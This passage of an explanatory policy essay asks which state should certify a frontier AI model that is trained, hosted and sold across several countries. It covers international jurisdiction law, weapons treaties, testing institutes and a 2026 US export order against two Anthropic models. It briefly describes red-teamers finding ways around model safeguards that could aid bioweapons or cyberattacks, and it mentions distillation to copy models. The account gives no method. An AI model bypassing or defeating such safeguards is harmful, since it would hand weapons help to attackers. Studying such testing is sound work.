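# Which State Certifies an AI Model Built, Hosted and Sold in Several Countries

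## How one AI model comes under several governments

A public authority, or a body it recognises, certifies an AI model by formally finding that the model meets a stated requirement. New aircraft types and medicines already need such a finding before anyone may sell them. One requirement governments could set for AI is a weapons-assistance ban, a rule that models must not give meaningful help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or with serious cyberattacks. No international ban that provides for certifying models appears to be in force as of December 2026.

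If states agreed on such a ban, they would have to decide which of them would certify each model. The answer isn't obvious for the most capable models, known as frontier models, because a company may have its headquarters in one state, rent computers in two others and sell to customers in a hundred.

### From the training run to the user

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. The weights start out random. During training, the developer's computers run huge amounts of text through the model, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This takes thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months. Later stages rely more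 on feedback, with the developer rewarding answers that solve a problem or follow an instruction. The model usually learns during these stages to refuse dangerous requests, such as one for the recipe for a nerve agent.

When training stops, what remains is a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive small enough for a pocket. Whoever holds the file and has enough chips can run the model. It also means that a developer can begin training in one country, copy the half-finished weights to a data center in a second and finish in a third. (Splitting a single stage between distant sites is harder, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.)

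To host a model, the developer or a cloud company copies the finished weights to one or more data centers and keeps the model running there for customers. When a user types a request into an app, the app sends it over the internet to a data center, where chips compute an answer and send it back. The user never receives the weights and generally can't tell which country the answer came from. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, and the people who download them then host the models wherever they are.

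Developers spread these steps across countries because engineers cluster in a few cities, while data centers go where electricity, land and chips are available. Governments have noticed that users can therefore be far from the machines they use. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, released a rule on remote use of advanced chips. The rule is meant to stop people from evading restrictions on exporting the chips by using them remotely through data centers in third countries (BIS 2026).

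### Tests, certificates and licences

In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of a strep drug that had passed the company's laboratory tests for flavor, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI in the United States, opens with this case and the 1938 law that followed, which required firms to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration and get its approval before selling a new drug.

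A test is a measurement, and its result means little until someone has decided what to measure and what result is good enough. A certificate is an authority's finding, based on the test results, that a product meets a written requirement. A licence is permission to train, sell or deploy a model. States often require a certificate before they grant a licence, but they don't have to. A government can grant a licence on grounds it never publishes, and a certificate can exist only as a mark that buyers look for.

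*Certified Safe* describes how AI models could be certified through a process based on the one the US Federal Aviation Administration uses for types of aircraft. A developer planning a training run above some large threshold of computation first needs a licence, called a training authorisation. To get it, the developer describes the model, estimates how its abilities will grow and agrees to security measures that the regulator can verify. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator writes a list of requirements (the "certification basis") and the developer plans experiments to meet each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card with the conditions for release, plus instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards. This process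 assumes that a single regulator has authority over the developer, the computers and the market.

In practice, the United States system in late 2026 looked more like a licence without a public certificate. In August, the administration finished designing voluntary tests of the hacking abilities of the most advanced American models (Rozen 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters). The official who announced the tests did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how anyone would report the results. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) describes the arrangement as a de facto licensing system and points out that the administration had not published the framework, so even the range of models it covers was uncertain. A nonprofit sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration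 then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Although the framework may well contain a clear standard, a foreign government deciding whether to trust a result under it would have no published text to compare with its own rules.

### The bodies that test models now

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In 2026 it took a new name, which is also the title of its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. According to the page, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of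 dangerous abilities, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and said that it had no permanent leader and no longer published its research.

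That counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which dates from November 2023. It has evaluated more than 30 frontier models but cannot impose decisions on companies or governments, Marta Granados Hernández wrote in 2026 for CEPA, a Washington policy institute. It also cannot make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it depends on developers' goodwill. In autumn 2026, it lost early access to new American models for 17 days.

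The European Union's AI Office is a regulator, and the only one of these bodies with a legal right to access models. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article published on the OECD's AI policy site while governments were founding these bodies, says the office can request information from model providers and apply sanctions to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The article adds that the Act guarantees the office comprehensive access to models, which institutes elsewhere often lack.

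An international network has linked the institutes since 2024. CEPA lists its founding members as the US, the UK, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and NIST has since published the network's work under the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The network is a forum for comparing methods and has no authority over any developer.

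None of the four appears to certify models. NIST's list of the American center's tasks includes evaluations, guidelines and help with voluntary standards, but not certification. The EU AI Office comes closest, but *AI Safety Institutes* describes powers to demand information and punish breaches, which are for enforcing rules rather than certifying models in advance. In Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the national accreditation service to certify the private firms that evaluate AI, rather than the models themselves. AISI would help set the requirements for those firms. The agreements between institutes don't provide for certifying models either. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments undertake to share information, explore coordinated evaluations and work on compatible standards.

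A legal right to access a model may matter less for certification than for testing. A state that bans the sale of uncertified models doesn't need to compel access, because developers that want to sell there will submit their models, much as drug companies submit trial results to the Food and Drug Administration. Testing institutes lack this leverage because they can't keep a product off the market.

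### What a certificate would have to establish

A certificate under a weapons-assistance ban would be based on findings about what help the model can give with weapons and what stops people from getting that help.

Evaluators usually measure a model's dangerous capabilities by uplift, which is how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it. In an invented example, 10 percent of a group of biology students can solve a hard step in producing a pathogen with a search engine alone, and 40 percent can with a search engine and the model, so the uplift is 30 percentage points. Evaluators need to measure uplift without the model's refusals, because a refusal gives little evidence of what the model can do. NIST reports that developers frequently give the American center versions with reduced or removed safeguards for this reason.

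The second finding concerns the safeguards, which include training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, filters that scan requests and answers, checks on customers' identities, and security that protects the weights from theft. Testers examine these safeguards by trying to break them. CEPA reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the British institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were gone by release. The institute had therefore tested a version that the public never used, so a certificate would have had to wait for another round of tests.

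If a model gives nobody meaningful help even with its safeguards off, the first finding is enough for a certificate. If it does give such help, the certificate depends on the second finding. This complicates the choice of certifying state, because only some safeguards are part of the weights and travel with them. Others, such as filters and customer checks, are part of the service around the model, so a data center in one country may run the weights behind a strict filter while a reseller in another runs the same weights behind a weak one. A usable certificate would therefore have to name the version of the weights, the safeguards, and the services and locations it covers, and someone would have to review it whenever one of these changed.

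How much help counts as "meaningful" is an open question. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, says there is no common way to identify when a model becomes dangerous and no agreed safeguards for each level of danger. Nuclear facilities have hazard categories with required protections, and the proposal would have federal agencies publish similar levels for AI within six months. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from early 2026, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". NIST's guidance on uplift, announced on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is a first public draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027. A state that wanted to certify models now would have to set its own threshold, which might differ from its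 neighbour's.

### Model M and the three rules

In a hypothetical case, the developer of Model M has its headquarters in state A. It does half of the training computation in A, 30 percent in B, and the final 20 percent in C. It hosts M in data centers in B and D and sells access to it in A, D and E. State F has no part in M, but someone could use M to attack F. When a customer in E types a request, chips in B or D compute the answer using weights that the developer finished training in C.

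Lawyers use the term "connecting factor" for a fact that ties a matter to a particular state. In AI certification, it is the fact that gives a state the duty to certify a model, and there are three main candidates.

Under a headquarters rule, the state where the developer is based (the home state) certifies the model, so only A certifies M.

A computing-location rule assigns certification to the host states, meaning those whose data centers train or run the model. If the rule is based on training, A, B and C all qualify unless it includes a way to choose among them. Choosing by largest share of computation would select A, and choosing by final stage would select C. If the rule is based on hosting, B and D are the certifiers.

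Under a market rule, each state where the developer offers the model, or where people use it, certifies it separately. These market states are A, D and E, so M would need three certificates.

| State | Its part in Model M | Headquarters rule | Computing-location rule (training) | Computing-location rule (hosting) | Market rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Developer's base, 50% of training, sales | Certifies | Certifies | – | Certifies |
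| B | 30% of training, hosting | – | Certifies | Certifies | – |
| C | Final 20% of training | – | Certifies | – | – |
| D | Hosting, sales | – | – | Certifies | Certifies |
| E | Sales | – | – | – | Certifies |
| F | None, but a possible victim | – | – | – | – |

No state certifies M under every rule. State A comes closest, because it certifies M under every rule except the one based on hosting. State C accounts for the smallest share of the computation, but if M's training followed the usual order, C is where the model learned what to refuse. State E's only link to M is its paying users, so it certifies M only under the market rule.

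F has no say under any of them. If a customer in E used M to break into the computers of F's hospitals, F would never have had a chance to examine the safeguards that failed. International law determines whether F could demand anything from the states that did examine them, or from the state where the attacker was.

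## What international law lets a state demand, and what weapons treaties require

If a customer in E used Model M to attack F's hospitals, F would probably want to prosecute someone, fine the developer and examine the model. These steps require different legal powers. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, distinguishes three kinds of jurisdiction, or legal authority of a state over people, things and events. Jurisdiction to prescribe is authority to make law. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is authority to apply the law to a particular person or thing, mostly through courts and administrative tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is authority to compel people to comply. A state can have the authority to make a rule for a foreign developer without having the authority to go and check whether the developer obeys it.

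### Making a rule and inspecting a laboratory

Suppose E bans offering uncertified models to its residents. The ban can cover a developer in A that has no office in E, because the sales happen in E. If the developer ignores the ban, E can fine it, seize any property it has in E and order local companies to stop processing its payments. But E cannot send inspectors to the laboratory in A, or to the data centers in B and C, unless those states agree. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, said the "first and foremost restriction" on a state is that it may not exercise power in another's territory unless some rule permits it. The court gave the example of a warship that comes upon a collision on the high seas, which would break international law if it sent an officer aboard the foreign vessel to take evidence.

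This limits how well E can test M by itself. Its testers can query M over the internet like any customer, but only with M's safeguards on, and measuring uplift requires a version without them. E can demand that version as a condition of sale, but it has no such leverage over the company that owns the data center in C if that company does no business in E.

Granting or refusing a certificate applies a rule to one product, so it probably counts as adjudication. Lawyers disagree about how far international law restricts this power. Dodge, Roberts and Stephan (2018), in *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law*, argue that customary international law generally sets no limits, apart from immunities such as those of foreign governments. Ryngaert thinks it can, especially where a state has no real connection with the matter. The dispute is mostly about private lawsuits and would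 seldom affect M, because any state that wanted to certify M would probably have some link to it.

### The *Lotus* judgment

On 2 August 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* and the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* collided on the high seas. The collier sank and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested its French officer of the watch, Demons, and a Turkish court sentenced him to 80 days in prison. France protested that only French courts could try him, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice.

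France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law authorising the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The judges split evenly in 1927, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. According to the judgment, a state acting in its own territory has "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its laws to events abroad, unless a specific rule prohibits it. The court found no such rule for collisions. The negligence took place on the French ship *Lotus*, but its effects occurred on the Turkish ship *Boz-Kourt*, which counted as Turkish territory. Each state could therefore try the whole incident, which the court called "concurrent jurisdiction".

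Judge Loder, in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, thought that a state's criminal law could not normally apply to what foreigners do abroad. But he noted an exception for offences against the state, its safety or its credit.

France also argued that the effective penalty for a negligent officer was cancelling his master's certificate, which was a matter for the state whose flag the ship flew. The court replied that Turkey was prosecuting a crime, not a breach of professional discipline, so it could proceed even though it could not cancel the certificate. Similarly, A could be the only state that certifies M, and E could still prosecute the developer after M is certified.

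States later changed the collision rule by treaty. Under Article 97 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the flag state or the accused person's own state may prosecute after a collision on the high seas, and only the state that issued a certificate may withdraw it.

### Which states can make rules for Model M

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, the American Law Institute's 1987 summary of the law, a state may make rules about conduct in its territory, conduct elsewhere that has or is meant to have substantial effects there, the activities of its nationals, and foreign conduct directed against its security. The 2018 fourth edition adds a more basic requirement, a "genuine connection" between the state and whatever it regulates. Neither edition binds other countries, though Ryngaert thinks both could be influential abroad.

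Territory gives A, B, C and D authority over M because part of its training or hosting takes place in each, and it gives E authority over sales to E's residents. Nationality strengthens A's position because A can regulate what its own company does abroad. E can also claim authority based on M's effects within its territory. The EU AI Act already covers foreign developers that sell in the EU. Britain has been making companies criminally liable for failing to prevent offences such as bribery and fraud across borders, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that it will treat crimes involving AI agents similarly.

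After an attack on its hospitals, F can prosecute the attacker because the effects occurred in F. It can perhaps also prosecute the developer for negligence, as Turkey prosecuted Demons for a collision he hadn't intended. Before an attack, M has had no effect in F and nobody has directed it against F's security. F could still forbid its own residents to use an uncertified M, but it would have a weak case for insisting that the developer get F's certificate before selling to people in E.

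Some territorial links may be too weak to give a state jurisdiction. Ryngaert doubts that a foreign transaction comes under American law merely because a bank in the United States clears the dollars. A request that only crosses B's cables on its way to D would raise the same doubt, but carrying out a fifth of a training run in a state is a stronger link.

Where several states have a valid ground, international law doesn't rank their claims. Under the 1987 Restatement, a state with a valid ground should still hold back if using it would be unreasonable given other states' interests. The 2018 edition treats reasonableness only as a guide to reading American statutes. Ryngaert agrees that too few states have followed the older rule to make it binding custom, although he thinks general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality still impose some restraint. He describes a 1993 case,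 *Hartford Fire*, in which the US Supreme Court applied American competition law to British reinsurers that were already regulated in Britain. M's developer could likewise hold a valid certificate from A and still have to satisfy E.

### The wording of the weapons treaties

The law of jurisdiction sets out what a state may do, and weapons treaties require it to do some of those things. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention promise never to assist anyone in an activity the convention forbids. The OPCW, which oversees the convention, has a checklist for legislators that includes this ban among the things national law must cover.

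Article VII(1) of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which appears in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *National Implementation Measures*, requires each party to prohibit people and companies from doing what the convention forbids, throughout its territory and wherever else international law recognises its jurisdiction. Each party must not permit these activities in any place under its control. It must also extend its criminal law to such activities anywhere in the world by "natural persons" who have its nationality.

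The last clause covers people but not companies. If an AI treaty copied it, A would have to extend its criminal law to its citizens who work on M at the data center in B, but not to the company's own conduct there. The clause on control wouldn't cover that conduct either, because it applies to places the state controls, such as a military base abroad, and not to a data center that a private company rents in B. A would be responsible for what the developer does at its headquarters, but making A responsible for all of the company's work worldwide would require stronger wording.

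Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to certification. Many toxic chemicals have ordinary uses (chlorine disinfects drinking water), so the convention allows them for peaceful purposes. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains that each state must make sure people produce, transfer and use them only for those purposes, in its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. Governments would have a similar task with a capable AI model, since most of its uses are harmless.

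The Biological Weapons Convention is shorter and has no separate clause on nationals. Under Article IV, which the National Academies Press reprints, each party must "prohibit and prevent" the making and keeping of biological weapons in its territory, "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". The word "prevent" suggests that passing a criminal law and waiting for someone to break it isn't enough, which supports testing models before release. However, Article IV covers acts such as developing and acquiring weapons, but not helping someone else do so. The promise not to assist is in Article III, as the UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* page shows. The parties' review conference has since asked them to prevent breaches of every article.

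The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) applies to all states, including those outside the two conventions. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allowed it to make binding rules, as Chatham House notes. States must outlaw the manufacture or acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors, and any assistance or financing for it. They must also control the export, transit and re-export of "related materials", which include technology that is on a national control list and could be used to design or make such weapons. A state that put a model's weights on its list might therefore bring them under the resolution. No clause makes one state responsible when a case involves several.

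None of these texts deals with cyberattacks, so a weapons-assistance ban would need new wording to cover them. They also don't settle whether a developer "assists" a poisoner who misuses its model without the developer's knowledge. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. It derives this duty from the right to life and from the precautionary principle, which says that states shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before acting against grave threats. The paper acknowledges that lawyers still debate the principle's legal meaning. Even if its argument succeeds, a state could meet this general duty without certifying anything.

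### Who would owe a duty for Model M

Suppose that states adopted a weapons-assistance ban and copied the wording of the conventions. The case for making several of them responsible for M would run as follows:

1. The ban binds states, which must pass laws to bind companies and individuals.
2. Each state answers for what people do in its territory and in other places under its jurisdiction or control.
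3. People can train, host and sell a single model in several such places.
4. Therefore several states owe a duty concerning the same model.

The argument seems sound, provided "jurisdiction" has a fairly narrow meaning. If it covered every ground on which a state may make rules, a state that merely feared an attack might have to police developers it couldn't reach. The Chemical Weapons Convention largely avoids this problem by referring to a "place" under a state's jurisdiction.

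The duties would also differ, because each state answers for acts and not for the model as a whole. C would have to stop anyone from training a forbidden model in its data center, but it would have no duty to supervise sales in E. If the developer has a subsidiary in E, E must regulate it as a company in its territory. If the developer only sells online from servers in B, the customer may be the only person involved who is in E. Wording like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention would then oblige E to stop the customer's weapons work, but perhaps not the developer's sale from abroad. E would find it harder to exclude that sale under Resolution 1540, because the paragraph requiring laws against "any non-State actor" doesn't mention territory.

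| State | What it would probably have to prevent | What it could inspect without another state's consent |
|---|---|---|
| A | Forbidden work by the developer in A and by A's citizens anywhere | Headquarters, half of the training, sales in A |
| B | Training or hosting a forbidden model in B | Data centers for 30% of the training and for hosting |
| C | Training a forbidden model in C | Data center for the final 20% of the training |
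| D | Hosting or selling a forbidden model in D | Data centers for hosting, sales in D |
| E | Weapons work by customers and sales by local companies; perhaps foreign online sales | Customers and sellers in E |
| F | Weapons work by people in F | No part of M's training, hosting or sale |

### Whether each state could wait for another

When several states owe a duty, each may leave the work to the others. Testing is expensive, so C, which accounts for a fifth of the training, might expect A to test M. A might leave the testing to E, whose residents use M.

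Weapons treaties already allow this kind of overlap. If a citizen of A makes nerve gas in B, Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires A and B each to have a criminal law against it, even if the other already does. Every party must also designate or establish its own national authority. The OPCW says each party must implement the convention effectively within its own jurisdiction.

In 2007, the International Court of Justice ruled on Bosnia's claim that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. All parties to the Genocide Convention share a duty to try to prevent genocide. The court held that each must use every means reasonably available to it, and that a state is responsible if it manifestly fails to take measures within its power that might have helped. Serbia's close political, military and financial ties to the Bosnian Serbs gave it more influence over them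 than any other party had, but its authorities did nothing and said they were powerless. The court found Serbia in breach of the duty to prevent genocide, although it did not attribute the massacre itself to Serbia. By analogy, C couldn't excuse its inaction by pointing to A, and A would have to do more than C because it has more influence over the developer.

I would not push the analogy too far.

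The court also held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place, so a similar rule for AI might leave a careless state unpunished until a catastrophe. Overlapping bans are also easier to comply with than overlapping certification requirements. A chemist can obey two states' bans on nerve gas by not making it, but two certifiers of an AI model would have to interpret uncertain test results, perhaps after paying for the same tests twice, and could reach different conclusions.

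A duty to use reasonable means also does not specify who must run the tests. C might meet its duty by securing its own data center and checking A's test report, if it had good reason to trust A. Several states could therefore be answerable for M while only one certified it.

Existing law doesn't say which state certifies the model. It gives F little claim before an attack and leaves A, B, C, D and E to settle the matter by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty against building AI capable of destroying humanity, would require each party to stop "any entity within its jurisdiction" from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. This is the usual treaty wording, and it could apply to several states at once. But the draft names the approvers for smaller runs that still need monitoring. An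 American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the training site, would have to agree in writing before training began.

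## Certification by the state of the developer's headquarters

The simplest treaty would have state A, where the developer is based, certify Model M. To adopt this headquarters rule, states would first have to agree on what counts as a headquarters, because large companies have ties to several countries.

### Three ways to locate a company

A company's place of incorporation is the state under whose law it is registered. Anyone can look it up, and international law generally relies on it. In 1970, the International Court of Justice rejected a Belgian claim against Spain over the bankruptcy of Barcelona Traction, an electricity company with mostly Belgian shareholders, because the company was Canadian. But a company can change its place of incorporation without moving anybody. In 2015, the American medical-device maker Medtronic bought Covidien, which was based in Ireland, and put the combined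 business under a new Irish parent, while its executives stayed in Minneapolis.

A company's place of management is the state where the people who run it make its main decisions. In 1906, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that De Beers, a South African company that mined diamonds in South Africa, owed British income tax because its directors controlled it from London. Place of management is harder to fake than place of incorporation, but it can be hard to determine when directors live in different countries and meet by video.

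A third test uses the nationality of the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain that no other company controls. The test still relies on incorporation or management to determine that nationality.

The three tests give different answers for Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models. It began as a London start-up that Google bought in 2014, and its main laboratory is still in London, though many of the people who build Gemini work in California. The incorporation test makes the London company British. The parent test makes it American, because its ultimate parent, Alphabet, is a Delaware corporation with its head office in California. The place-of-management test could give either answer, depending on whether the decision that matters is the laboratory's decision to train a model or Google's decision to sell it.

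American export law defines a "foreign person" to include any entity not incorporated in the United States, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on an American order of June 2026. Under an order using that definition, the London company could count as a foreign person and need a licence to receive a model it helped to build.

Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and data analysis, launched in March 2025. Its developer, a start-up whose engineers were in China, moved its headquarters and core engineers to Singapore that summer and laid off much of its Chinese staff. In December the American company Meta announced that it was buying the firm. The place-of-management test would have made China the certifying state in the spring and Singapore in the autumn, and the parent test would have made it the United States once the sale closed.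 Despite the move, China's commerce ministry announced in January 2026 that it would review whether the deal complied with Chinese rules, including those on technology exports. Manus is an imperfect example because it ran largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so no frontier model moved with it.

The power to order or stop a release matters most for certification. A treaty could require each developer to name the officers who approve releases, and could make the state where they work responsible for certification. If a parent company can overrule those officers, the parent's state would certify the model instead. Under this rule, the United States would probably certify Gemini, and Britain would have no say in the certificate even though it hosts the main laboratory.

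### Why the home state might be the best certifier

State A has power over the people who make the developer's decisions. It can question executives under oath, search the developer's offices and prosecute an engineer who falsifies a test. State E can impose fines and sales bans, but these matter to the developer only if it earns a lot there. An order from A could also stop M everywhere at once, because the developer can switch the model off in B and D as easily as in A.

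A can also act early. M acquires its dangerous abilities during training, perhaps months before anyone in E can buy it, and a thief could copy the weights in the meantime. A could require the developer to announce a training run, let inspectors watch it and wait for approval before the next stage. *Certified Safe*, the American proposal modelled on aircraft certification, depends on this kind of early contact between regulator and developer.

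The rule would also give each firm a single certifier. The same inspectors would examine successive models and learn how the company trains them, what it tends to overlook and whom to ask. Bank regulators divide their work similarly, with the home authority supervising the whole group. The developer would have to give a version of M without safeguards to one government instead of three or four, which would reduce the opportunities for theft.

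All this holds only if A has competent testers. Most of the leading developers are headquartered in the United States, but the US testing center has a far smaller budget than Britain's.

### Why other states might object

Developers pay taxes in their home state, employ its voters and may supply its army, so strict certification would hurt the state's own economy for the sake of people abroad. Companies also have more influence at home. On 2 June 2026, an American executive order asked developers to submit models voluntarily for testing 30 days before release. The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

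A government may also use certification to punish a company it dislikes, and foreign customers would then lose a safe model over a dispute that doesn't involve them. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the US government when the Commerce Department intervened in June 2026. The Pentagon had labelled it a risk to the military supply chain earlier that year, the first time an American company had received that label, and the two sides were still in court.

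The second danger is that the developer might respond to slow, strict tests in A by moving to a state that wants the jobs and has looser requirements. The weights are easy to move, and only a few hundred people may understand how to train the next model. The company would only have to file some papers if its headquarters were defined by incorporation. Defining headquarters by management would require the company to move its leaders, which is harder but, as the Manus case suggests, quite possible.

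A home state can make it harder for a developer to leave. A could forbid the export of the weights, so that the developer would have to leave M behind and train again. A treaty could also keep A responsible for any model whose training began there, or keep it responsible for the first two years after the developer moves. Neither measure would help with a founder who left A before training anything.

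The third objection is that most states would have no say. American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) presents the French company Mistral as the EU's only serious contender. Two governments would therefore issue almost every certificate, and about 190 others, including F, would have to accept their decisions.

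### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026, the United States gave the clearest example so far of a home state's power over a model. Anthropic, based in San Francisco, had recently released Fable 5 to the public. It had also given a small group of approved organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with certain safeguards lifted (the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps both people who want to repair them and people who want to exploit them.

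On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company would need an individual licence before it exported either model anywhere in the world or gave access to any foreign national, including one in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report that quotes the letter, says Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

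Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can privately notify a company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, without first publishing a draft or inviting comments. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

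The order covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies, but the legal grounds Lutnick cited were narrower. He cited a regulation on exports that could serve military intelligence in a defined set of countries, among them Russia, China and Venezuela. He also cited a provision of the 2018 export control law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

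Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that such a ban could lock out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

Some of the roughly 200 organisations that had been using an earlier preview of Mythos, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept their access after the shutdown (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

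The government never published its reasons for the order, but David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, and Sacks said the weakness amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration issued the order as a last resort.

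According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had seen a demonstration in which Fable, asked to read some code and repair its flaws, found a few minor ones that were already known and that other public models could also find. Before the launch, the US government, the British institute and several private groups had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal method of bypassing them. Anthropic said that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

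The public record doesn't show which side was right about the danger, but the evidence favours Anthropic on the quality of the procedure. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* observes that the order rested on no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) to ask what evidence he had, whether the department had tested other developers' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. A published certificate would have answered most of these questions in advance.

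The order was also a poor fit for the danger because it sorted people by nationality rather than by threat, as IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* puts it. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while barring a French engineer who was protecting a power grid.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Export law developed to govern things that cross borders, such as machines, blueprints and computer programs. When someone in Paris types a request to Fable, the weights stay in a data center and only an answer reaches Paris. The Commerce Department's power to issue its order depends on what, if anything, Anthropic exports in that exchange. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities.

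The export might be the weights, the clearest case because they are the technology itself. But they stay in the data center, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees and attempts to copy the model to a foreign data center.

The export might instead be Fable's answers. American export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. If Fable explained how to build such software, the explanation could be an export. This theory would justify blocking certain answers, but it is a weak basis for banning the whole model. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick's letter didn't mention particular answers.

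Under another theory, giving a foreigner access to the model is an export, whatever the model replies. The order needed this theory or something close to it, but the theory is a considerable stretch, according to the essay. Under the regulations, giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country only if the company "releases" it. In 2016, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that briefly seeing an item, or merely being able to access the technology, isn't necessarily a release. The bureau had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

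Commerce's best reply probably concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. Commerce could argue that if access lets a foreigner extract the technology, access amounts to a release. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can, with much effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on deemed exports don't cover that version.

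In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access by foreigners, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law didn't cover such access. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds.

The scope of A's licence requirement affects foreign testing institutes. If it covers only the weights, an institute in E can send M unlimited requests over the internet, and the developer could let it query a version without safeguards. The institute would need a licence only to hold a copy of the weights. If the requirement covers dangerous answers, testers would be worse off than ordinary customers, because their job is to draw out such answers. If it covers access, A could stop every foreign tester from using M with one letter.

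### Europe's wait for access

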